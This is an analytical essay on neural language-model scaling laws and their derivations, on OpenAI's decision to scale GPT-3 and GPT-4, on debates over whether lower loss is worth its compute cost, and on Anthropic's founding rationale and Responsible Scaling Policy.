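| Parameters | 2.2 billion tokens | 22 billion tokens | Unlimited tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.86 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
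| 1 billion | 2.62 | 2.37 | 2.32 |
| 10 billion | 2.55 | 2.12 | 1.95 |

Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by only 0.07 with 2.2 billion training tokens, but by 0.25 with 22 billion. To keep the overfitting penalty constant, the data must grow as the number of parameters to the power 0.74, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text.

Recent work supports the 2020 formula's idea that size and data interact, though not every detail of the formula. Its main rival is the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. The Chinchilla formula sums a term for size, a term for data and a floor, so the gain from extra parameters does not depend on the amount of data. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on two large grids of training runs and found that extra parameters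 helped more when there was more data. They raised the sum of Chinchilla's size and data terms to a power, as in the 2020 formula, and kept Chinchilla's floor and separate exponents. In most of their tests, this cut errors on held-out runs by a factor of 1.5 to 3 compared with Chinchilla.

The original formula does less well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests formulas by fitting them to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then predicting runs with other ratios. The 2020 formula explained about 50 per cent of the variation in those other runs, compared with 78 per cent for Chinchilla's. Part of the gap arose because the optimiser failed to move the constants from their starting values in some fits. This result is compatible with that of Videau and colleagues, because they did not test the 2020 formula itself,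 which has no floor.

### Dividing a compute budget

Someone with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model briefly or a smaller one for longer. To find the best division, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after S training steps, on the assumption that text never runs out:

L = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S)^α_S,

with α_N = 0.077 and α_S = 0.76. The first term is the loss that the model would reach if training went on for ever. The second is the additional loss from stopping after S steps, and it shrinks much faster.

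The compute is C = 6 × N × B × S, where B is the batch size in tokens. The derivation sets B to the critical batch size, which grows as the loss falls:

B = B_*/L^(1/α_B), with α_B = 0.21.

Replacing S by C/(6NB) gives

L = (N_c/N)^α_N + (6 × N × B × S_c/C)^α_S.

With C fixed, a larger model lowers the first term and raises the second, because the budget then pays for fewer steps. If N grows by 1 per cent, the first term falls by about α_N per cent of its value and the second rises by about α_S per cent of its value. B also depends on the loss, but at the best N a small change in N leaves the loss unchanged, so B stays the same too. The gain and the cost balance when

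α_N × (N_c/N)^α_N = α_S × (S_c/S)^α_S.

The second term is then about 10 per cent of the first (α_N/α_S = 0.077/0.76). So for any amount of compute, the most efficient run stops when the loss is about 10 per cent above the level the model would eventually reach.

The way each quantity grows follows from the same condition. Because the two terms are fixed shares of the loss,

N ∝ L^(−1/α_N), S ∝ L^(−1/α_S) and B ∝ L^(−1/α_B).

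Multiplying them gives the compute:

C ∝ L^−(1/α_N + 1/α_B + 1/α_S).

The three fractions are about 13.0, 4.8 and 1.3, which add up to 19.1. The loss therefore falls as C^(−1/19.1), or C^−0.052, close to the measured exponent of 0.050. The best model size grows as C^(13.0/19.1), or C^0.68. Kaplan and colleagues predict 0.71 because they use a slightly higher compute exponent of 0.054. They got 0.73 when they measured the best model size at each budget directly. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the amount of data then grows as C^0.27.

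| Increase in compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.07 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 5.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 billion times | 3.7 million times | 270 times | 145 times | 1.9 times |

Nearly all the additional compute goes into a larger model. Most of the additional text goes into larger batches, which many processors can share, so the number of steps hardly changes. According to the fits, the best model for one petaflop-day has about 1.3 billion parameters and trains on about 20 billion tokens. For a thousand petaflop-days, it has about 200 billion parameters and trains on about 130 billion tokens, so the text per parameter drops from 15 tokens to less than one.

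Larger models need so little text because they learn more from each token. To reach a given loss, the largest models needed almost a hundred times less text than the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

This went against normal practice. Researchers usually trained a model until it was close to convergence, defined in the paper as within 2 per cent of its final loss. According to the fitted formulas, a model 2.7 times as large could reach the same loss in about an eighth of the steps, with 65 per cent less compute.

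The model size also doesn't have to be exact. A model with between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best number of parameters needs at most 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. But because the compute needed changes so little near the best size, that size is hard to locate precisely, and a small error in the exponent becomes a large error in predicted size when extrapolated over many powers of ten in compute. The exponent of 0.73 did turn out to be too high. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced much of the error to leaving out the embedding parameters in an experiment on small models.

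### A contradiction between the laws

As compute grows, the recommended split adds so little text that it eventually conflicts with the data law. Under this split, a run of C petaflop-days processes about 20 billion × C^0.27 tokens. Under the data law, a model trained on D tokens of text cannot reach a loss below (5.4 × 10^13/D)^0.095. Combining these gives a lower limit that falls only as C^−0.026, while under the compute law, loss falls as C^−0.050.

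| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss by the compute law | Lowest loss by the data law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The lines for the compute law and the data law cross at about 11,000 petaflop-days and a loss of 1.67. Beyond that point, the compute law gives a lower loss than the data law allows, so at least one of the fits must stop holding. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at roughly 10^4 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats per token. Their largest runs had used roughly a thousandth of that compute.

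They warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. For example, their paper gives the text needed for a one-petaflop-day run as 20 billion tokens in one place and 40 billion in another, and using the larger number moves the crossing to about 100,000 petaflop-days.

They thought the obvious interpretation was that the laws break down at or before the crossing. They also conjectured that a model at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in its text, in which case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss of language.

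The conjecture is a strong conclusion to draw from the data, because two straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, whether or not anything happens there. The compute at the crossing is also uncertain by a factor of ten, so the loss there could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 1.9 nats. The first large extension of the trend did not settle the matter. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, reported that the compute law held for two more powers of ten with at most a slight deviation.

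### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020 much of the same team tested whether the laws applied only to language. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems. A program can turn each of these into a sequence of tokens, for example by listing an image's colour values pixel by pixel, so the models could still learn by predicting the next token.

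This time the results usually fitted a power law with a floor. The table gives some of the fits for compute. The exponent for text is not comparable with the others because its formula has no floor.

| Data | Floor (nats per token) | Exponent for compute | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | none found | 0.048 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
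| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

Henighan and colleagues interpreted the floor as the entropy of the data, its true unpredictability. The rest of the loss then measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For 8 × 8 images, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of a floor of 602, so they were nearly perfect predictors. According to the fitted curve, getting within one nat would take about 1,900 petaflop-days. For 32 × 32 images it would take about 3 × 10^26 petaflop-days, far more than any conceivable computer could provide.

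However, a fitted floor can differ from the entropy. A mathematics problem has a definite answer, so an ideal predictor would have a loss of zero, but the fit for mathematics has a floor of 0.14. The test problems were harder than any in the training set, and the team expected some loss to remain on them however well a model did in training. For text, even the GPT-3 results did not bend enough to give a meaningful estimate of the floor.

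The team took models trained to predict 32 × 32 images and trained them further to classify photographs. Classification kept improving with model size, following a power law, even at sizes where the loss on predicting images had almost levelled off.

The exact shape of the network also mattered more here. The best networks for images and mathematics were about 5 times as wide as they were deep, while the best ones for language were at least ten times wider relative to their depth.

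The exponent for the best model size was close to 0.7 for every kind of data, which surprised the team. This consistency is good evidence that the exponent does not come from the structure of language, but weaker evidence that the value is right, because the experiments shared much of their method, including excluding embeddings from the parameter count.

The image experiments produced the same contradiction between the compute and data laws, and Henighan and colleagues proposed an explanation. A small model learns only part of what it could from a token the first time it sees it. Larger models learn more, and their learning curves move closer to the limit set by the data law. Once a model learns nearly everything it can in one pass, making it larger helps little, and further progress requires more data. The compute curve would then bend to follow the data law, and the best split between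 model size and data would change.

This explanation fits the image results better than the conjecture about entropy. For images, the team subtracted the estimated floor before comparing the laws, and the lines still crossed while some reducible loss remained. A crossing therefore need not mark the point where a model has learned everything. The team said it had not tested the explanation.

### The stated caveats

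Besides the lack of a theory, Kaplan and colleagues listed several weaknesses in the 2020 experiments. They were not confident that their formula for the critical batch size held far outside the range of losses they had measured, and an error there would change how long large runs take. They had not studied very small datasets thoroughly or tuned the techniques that reduce overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Better techniques might change the results for limited data, possibly including their overall pattern.

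"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" used a simplified formula for compute, which could distort the laws for models that process very long passages at once. The researchers also thought they might have failed to tune some setting that affects scaling, such as the size of the random numbers a network starts with.

The best learning rate depends on how far training will go, and a short run may be able to use a higher one. Under the team's formulas for dividing compute, training should stop well before convergence, but the team had not tried higher learning rates on such runs.

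## The scaling bet and how OpenAI acted on it

The 2020 formulas predicted how far a larger training run would lower the loss, but not whether the run would be worth its price. OpenAI's decision to spend heavily on larger runs is the scaling bet, and the argument for it needs four premises:

1. Loss falls predictably with compute over the range that researchers have measured.
2. The same law holds well beyond that range.
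3. A lower loss brings abilities that people value.
4. Those abilities are worth more than they cost.

Kaplan and colleagues had strong evidence for the first premise and some for the second, since a trend that has held over eight powers of ten may well hold over two more. Their experiments provided little evidence about whether a larger model would be worth its cost. A model's loss could fall as predicted while it learned only things nobody would pay for, such as rare spellings and the wording of legal notices. Or the model could become very useful but cost more than customers could pay.

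*Will scaling work?* (2023), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is an imaginary debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer expects a trend that has held over eight orders of magnitude to hold for eight more. The sceptic doubts that enough text exists for that. He also raises two objections that more text would not answer: nobody cares about next-token prediction for its own sake, and the popular tests of ability mostly reward memorised facts.

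### The scaling hypothesis and "The Bitter Lesson"

The bet is narrower than the scaling hypothesis, the idea that scale is enough for general intelligence. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gave a well-known statement of the hypothesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after GPT-3 came out in 2020. The strong form holds that once researchers have found a network design they can enlarge fairly uniformly, they need only train ever larger versions on varied data. More sophisticated behaviour would then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of the data. In the weak form, which Branwen attributes to Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind but can then scale it up.

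The bet can pay off even if the strong hypothesis is false, because a company can earn back the cost of a model that writes good code but never becomes generally intelligent. If general intelligence takes a training run that nobody can afford, the bet could fail even though the hypothesis is true.

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed seventy years of AI research and argued that general methods that exploit more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition. The essay contains no formula, and it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular training run will be worth its cost.

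One can accept Sutton's lesson and still reject the bet on language models, as Sutton himself seems to do. Patel, who had interviewed Sutton, described Sutton's objection in a 2026 conversation with Amodei, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. As Patel paraphrased it, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and compute, plus specially built practice environments, to learn to use Excel.

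### What Amodei and Sutskever believed before 2020

Amodei says he formed his view of scaling gradually between 2014 and 2017. He told Patel how it began in an earlier interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023). At Baidu, his job was to build the best speech-recognition system he could, and he had plenty of data and processors. He tried adding layers, training for longer and adding data, and the system improved very consistently. At first he assumed this was peculiar to speech.

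Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and became its chief scientist, had independently reached a similar conviction. He had helped build AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 drew many researchers to neural networks. Shortly before OpenAI started, he told Amodei, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that the pattern was general, and that researchers mainly had to give the models good data and enough room and avoid numerical mistakes. He later saw the same pattern in Dota 2 and in robotics. He attributed the difficulties in robotics, which many people considered a counterexample, to a shortage of data.

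Amodei wrote these ideas up in an internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he dates to 2017. Its thesis was that clever new techniques matter much less than a few basic factors. In the 2026 interview he recalled seven:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or earning a reward for reaching a goal
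6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the calculations numerically stable

Amodei was recalling this about nine years later, and the date may be slightly off. He said GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. Either way, he wrote the document well before the scaling paper, and it covered robotics and game-playing as well as language.

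The 2020 experiments tested only part of this list. They used one collection of training text and one objective, so they could not show how much the breadth of the data mattered. Amodei thinks it mattered a great deal, because GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow range of literary text, did not generalise well, and he saw broad generalisation only once GPT-2 was trained on pages from across the web.

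He was also not certain that scaling would work. When he first saw the language-model results in 2019, he put the chance that they would lead to extremely capable AI at about 50 per cent, far higher than he thought most people would have said.

OpenAI was also looking for large sums of money before anyone there had fitted the scaling laws. By 2017 its founders had concluded that advanced AI would take more money than a nonprofit could raise, and they were discussing a for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). The laws therefore supported a view that the company's leaders already held. They also gave the company a way to estimate how big a model to build, how much text to train it on, and what result would count as a failure.

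### GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which took

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 operations,

or about 3,640 petaflop-days. Branwen gives an estimated cost of about $5 million.

OpenAI followed the 2020 recommendation to put most of the compute into a larger model and to stop well before convergence. One can get close to the model's actual size from the published fits:

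- At 3,640 petaflop-days, the compute law predicts a loss of 1.76.
- The most efficient run stops about 10 per cent above the loss that the model would eventually reach, so the eventual loss should be about 1.60.
- By the size law, a model that would eventually reach 1.60 has about 180 billion parameters.

OpenAI may not have done the calculation this way, and the close agreement is partly luck. Kaplan and colleagues' direct fit for the best model size gives roughly 500 billion parameters for the same compute. The size exponent is so small that a 1 per cent error in the predicted loss changes the answer by about 14 per cent. So the laws pointed to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but not to any particular number. (DeepMind later found that the recommended split was wrong and that GPT-3 had seen too little text for its size.)

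GPT-3's loss came out very close to the prediction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* plots results for GPT-3, seven smaller versions and six tiny models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The line on the chart, 2.57 × C^−0.048 with C in petaflop-days, gives a loss of 1.73 at GPT-3's compute. The 2020 law predicted 1.76. The difference is less than 2 per cent and means little, because GPT-3 trained on a different mix of text.

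Many people had expected worse results. Judging from other companies' large models, Branwen had thought that the scaling curves were starting to bend and that it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters. He thought Google had the hardware and money for a similar project but lacked the belief in scaling. After GPT-3's release, a participant at a workshop on large language models said that the growth in ability with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

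That was a generous reading of the evidence. GPT-3 had extended the loss trend by two orders of magnitude, but its training run used a little less than the roughly 10,000 petaflop-days at which the compute law and the data law conflict, so it could not show what would happen beyond that point.

GPT-3's abilities were a bigger surprise than its loss. It could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its input, with no further training. Branwen knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did. GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, at 1.73 nats compared with 2.30. Branwen wrote that the loss had halved, but he was comparing GPT-3's figure in nats with GPT-2's figure in bits, which is 3.3. If anything, the correction helps the case for scaling, because a smaller fall in loss brought the same new abilities.

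Still, even Amodei was not convinced after GPT-3 that pretraining larger models was the best way to spend more money. He told Patel in the 2023 interview that GPT-3 seemed to have captured the essence of language, and that in 2020 he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than scaling up further. He expected scaling to keep working, but the size of the further gains surprised him.

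### GPT-4

GPT-4 was too large for OpenAI to train many times over to find the best settings. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI therefore developed training methods that behave predictably at different scales, so that it could use small runs to predict the results of the large one.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The team fitted a power law that levels off at a minimum loss, and made the prediction shortly after the main run started, without using any of that run's partial results. They measured the loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate and shows GPT-4's result on the fitted curve.

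This is better evidence for extrapolation than GPT-3 was. The gap between the fitted models and the target was a factor of 10,000, and the team made its prediction before it knew the result. But outsiders can't repeat the test, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, data or compute. A successful forecast also depends on the engineering, because a less careful team's training run might miss the predicted curve.

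OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to usefulness. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The team found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^−k,

with positive constants α and k. They fitted it to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded their predictions before training ended. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

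The method works only if small models solve each problem at least occasionally. If they never do, there is no pass rate to extrapolate, so the method can't forecast an ability that first appears in the large model. The pass rate on an individual problem could also fall as models get larger.

The report acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on a task called hindsight neglect. In this task, a model must judge whether taking a gamble was a good decision given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Earlier models had done worse on the task as they grew larger. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. Amodei compares the loss to average weather, which forecasters can predict well, and a specific ability to the weather on a particular day.

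### Is a lower loss worth the cost?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, that the well-known scaling-law charts show how badly language models scale. At the 2020 exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the compute it requires grows that steeply. The charts look encouraging because both axes are logarithmic and the designers stretched the vertical axis to fill the page.

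Ord makes the same point with OpenAI's models. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and by his figures GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By the 2020 law, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only 19 per cent. In most fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would see needing another 70-fold increase as a bad sign. Ord calls the result "poor but predictable scaling".

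The arithmetic is right, but the twentieth power depends on his measuring accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, and there is no special reason to prefer that measure. When the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.73, accuracy by that measure rises by a third, while perplexity falls by nearly half, from 10 to 5.6. If the loss has a floor, halving it may be impossible with any amount of compute, although the model could still come close to perfect prediction. The compute costs the same whichever measure is used, but the steepness of the curve can't settle whether the improvement is worth that cost.

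Ord himself gives the main reply, that usefulness need not be proportional to loss. Financial returns may rise very quickly as quality improves. When the first laws appeared, a big company could also afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible reward was a system that could do more than half of all human work.

Branwen offers a reason to expect large gains from small reductions in loss. A model first learns common things, such as letter frequencies and spelling, and these account for most of the early fall in loss. The things it learns later are rarer and harder. For example, any reader would notice the mistakes of a model that chose at random between "he" and "she" in sentences like "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things", but getting such pronouns right lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track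 of who is alive in a story, or following a long argument, may lower it by even less. Branwen writes that "the last bits are deepest". This is a plausible account of why the last reductions in loss might matter most, but it does not show that a training program will achieve them at an affordable cost, and Branwen says that the argument had never convinced him before GPT-3.

A simple model shows how quickly value has to grow. Suppose that the value of a model is proportional to 1/L^k. The compute needed is proportional to 1/L^20, so

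value ∝ C^(k/20).

If k is above 20, value grows faster than compute, and each larger run returns more per dollar than the last. Ord notes that such increasing returns would explain why a few companies are each investing as much as they can. If k is below 20, returns diminish, but the next run may still be worth more than it costs. In the hypothetical example below, the first model costs $1 million to train and is worth $100 million, and each successor uses 70 times as much compute at the same price per operation.

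| Model | Training cost | Value if k = 10 | Value if k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Second | $70 million | $840 million | $7 billion |
| Third | $4.9 billion | $7 billion | $490 billion |
| Fourth | $343 billion | $59 billion | $34 trillion |

With k = 10, the second and third models make money and the fourth loses $284 billion. After the first three models, a company would have a perfect record and no obvious reason to stop. With k = 20, the fourth model would be worth a large share of the world's annual output, so value can't grow as fast as compute indefinitely.

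OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has in effect claimed that k is high. In *Three Observations* (2025), he wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the value of a steady increase in intelligence is "super-exponential". Because an exponential of a logarithm gives back the original quantity, value that grows faster than exponentially with intelligence must eventually grow faster than the resources. If Altman is right, the fourth premise holds easily, but his claim is the point in dispute, and his company needs investors to believe it.

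Better algorithms also lower the cost of training. Ord cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute has grown about 4 times a year, while improved algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by about 3 times a year. Together they increase effective compute 12-fold each year, a rate at which a million-fold increase takes about five and a half years. Ord objects that the algorithms only reduce the constant in front of the curve and leave its steepness unchanged. That objection is serious for a computer scientist studying the limits of a method, but it matters less to a company deciding whether to pay for the next model, because the same result still costs a third as much.

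### OpenAI's compute spending in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expected to spend about $50 billion on computing power that year, nearly 1,700 times the roughly $30 million it spent in 2017, according to The Standard (2026). Epoch AI puts the 2026 figure at roughly triple the 2025 one. This spending covers research and running models for customers as well as training.

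In February, OpenAI was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. A July presentation raised the projected spending to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

Revenue is the most direct evidence of what customers think the models are worth, and it has risen about as fast as the spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) reports that the company's compute and infrastructure spending grew about 90-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Amodei puts Anthropic's revenue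 at about $100 million by the end of 2023, and You and Bye cite a report that it reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026, about 650 times as much.

These figures are strong evidence that people value what the companies sell, but weaker evidence about pretraining, because reinforcement learning, better products and cheaper computing all contributed to the revenue.

OpenAI is also still spending far more than it earns. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. Its spending accelerated in the second half of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company is on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027.

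## The outlook on which Anthropic was founded

Some of the people who had made the scaling bet at OpenAI also worried that, if models predictably became more capable as they grew, researchers had limited time to learn how to make them safe. Anthropic's founders concluded that this work needed a company that trained large models itself.

### The departures from OpenAI

Seven people who left OpenAI around the end of 2020 founded Anthropic: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. Dario Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown had worked on the 2020 scaling paper. Tom Henighan also joined, so half of the paper's ten authors ended up at Anthropic. According to TMTPost, the founders met in a backyard, masked and six feet apart, because of the pandemic.

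They kept hiring physicists. Daniela Amodei has said that two-thirds of the first fifteen or so employees had physics doctorates. The company's "Physicist Pipeline" brought in people with strong quantitative skills and taught them machine learning.

Belief in scaling was part of the reason Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on its strategy, the company wrote that many of its staff had thought very rapid progress likely since the discovery of the scaling laws. The laws had helped to justify the cost of GPT-3, but the team that built it also wanted AI that could read and write, because it would be easier to experiment on how such a system deals with human values.

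However, belief in scaling can't explain the split, because the people who stayed at OpenAI shared it. Amodei's other explanation, which he gave to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024, is that he thought it more productive to leave with people he trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's vision. He said the founders had not left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or over selling AI products, but had their own view of how to do such things cautiously and honestly.

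The company's legal structure also reflects this concern with who is in charge. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a special share gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, outsiders depend more on the founders' judgement than on the trust.

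### The argument of "Core Views on AI Safety"

The 2023 essay starts from the rapid growth of training compute and the gains that scaling laws predict from it. Anthropic wrote that in 2019 its founders still thought weaknesses such as logical reasoning, long-term memory and handling images as well as text might be "walls" that would stop progress. By 2023 they no longer considered reasoning and images to be walls. Training also cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, so there was money for much larger runs.

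In a footnote, the company gave rough figures for how much compute had grown and how much further it expected compute to grow over the next five years. The last column below shows what the 2020 compute law, with its exponent of 0.05, implies for each step.

| Step | Increase in compute | Fall in loss by the 2020 law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 250 times | 24% |
| GPT-3 to the best models of early 2023 | 50 times | 18% |
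| The following five years | 1,000 times | 29% |

Anthropic expected the third step to bring a much larger jump in ability than the first, perhaps to human level on most tasks. The predicted fall in loss is only slightly larger, so the scaling laws can't support that expectation by themselves. The company admitted that it was relying on intuition for this part of the forecast, and that most of the disagreement among its staff was about it. It cautiously concluded that there was a more than 10 per cent chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. Even a one-in-ten chance of something so consequential is a good reason to begin safety research early.

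The essay's next premise is that nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably behave well. Anthropic compared the problem to chess, where a novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves, and people may have the same difficulty supervising an AI system more competent than they are. The company also feared that rapid progress would disrupt economies and the balance of power between countries, which would make careful development harder.

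Anthropic then argued that researchers can't solve these problems by reasoning alone or by experimenting only on small models. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only with a capable model. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model helps to train itself by judging its own answers against written principles, so it must be able to judge them well. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to convince anyone.

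Loss falls predictably with scale, so Anthropic expected powerful models soon. But it thought small models were a poor substitute for large ones, because particular abilities are harder to forecast than loss, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.

The last step is from needing access to frontier models, the most capable of their time, to needing a company that builds them. Anthropic's practical reason was that researchers cannot examine a network's internal workings or change its training just by sending questions to another company's model. But the founders had had full access to such models at OpenAI, so the step also depends on their belief that safety would not come first there, which the essay does not argue for. The practical reason has weakened somewhat since late 2026, when Anthropic began working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. They can study a frontier model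 closely without training one, but only with the developer's permission.

The essay allowed that the plan might fail, and described possible worlds ranging from ones where existing safety methods are nearly sufficient to ones where the problem has no solution. In the worst case, Anthropic said, its job would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm so that governments and others could stop dangerous development. Because this case might look like the best one until very late, Anthropic wrote that developers should act as if they might be in it until they have good evidence otherwise.

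### Does another frontier developer speed up the race?

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a company that builds frontier models to study their dangers also gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and it described two precautions. It generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It had also held back the first version of its model Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, and used it for safety research until other companies' public models had partly caught up.

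Holding Claude back probably delayed one product but did not prevent the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and other companies hurried to respond. Anthropic's restraint also weakened as it grew. When it released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it said the model beat its competitors on most common tests. Critics say early investors and staff had the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. A magazine feature reposted on Readwise describes Anthropic in early 2025 rushing to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet as competitors hurried out their own models, while also closing a funding round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

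In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objected that the essay hardly discussed incentives. He argued that the founders, investors and employees would all gain a great deal from going faster, so a claim that they would resist doing so needed a proper defence. He also asked why other laboratories would pay any attention to Anthropic's safety research.

Amodei's answer is the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and then uses competition to make others adopt it too. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people have done this, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

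He concedes that the two aims conflict, because the leading company has the most influence over the others but also accelerates the field. He thinks the record supports the strategy, and points to occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead. Those sacrifices are some evidence that the company is sincere, but they don't show that the strategy has achieved its purpose, which is to make total risk lower than it would have been without Anthropic. Nobody can measure that difference directly.

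The evidence on speed is better. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). So the company is now adding to the pace of progress, whether or not it was in 2022. Whether its influence on other companies' safety practices makes up for that is still a matter of judgement.

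### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In the 2023 essay, Anthropic promised to publish commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. It published them that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, would need level 3 safeguards. If those safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training.

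Anthropic drew its testing schedule from scaling research. It was to test for dangerous abilities each time effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute, had grown fourfold. Under the 2020 scaling law, a fourfold increase lowers the loss by about 7 per cent. Epoch AI's estimates imply that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so a fourfold increase takes just under seven months. Regular tests made sense because a developer could not be sure which new abilities the extra compute would bring.

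Anthropic first applied the policy's level 3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. OpenAI also published a policy based on capability thresholds in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. These two policies are probably the best evidence for the Race to the Top, although the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023.

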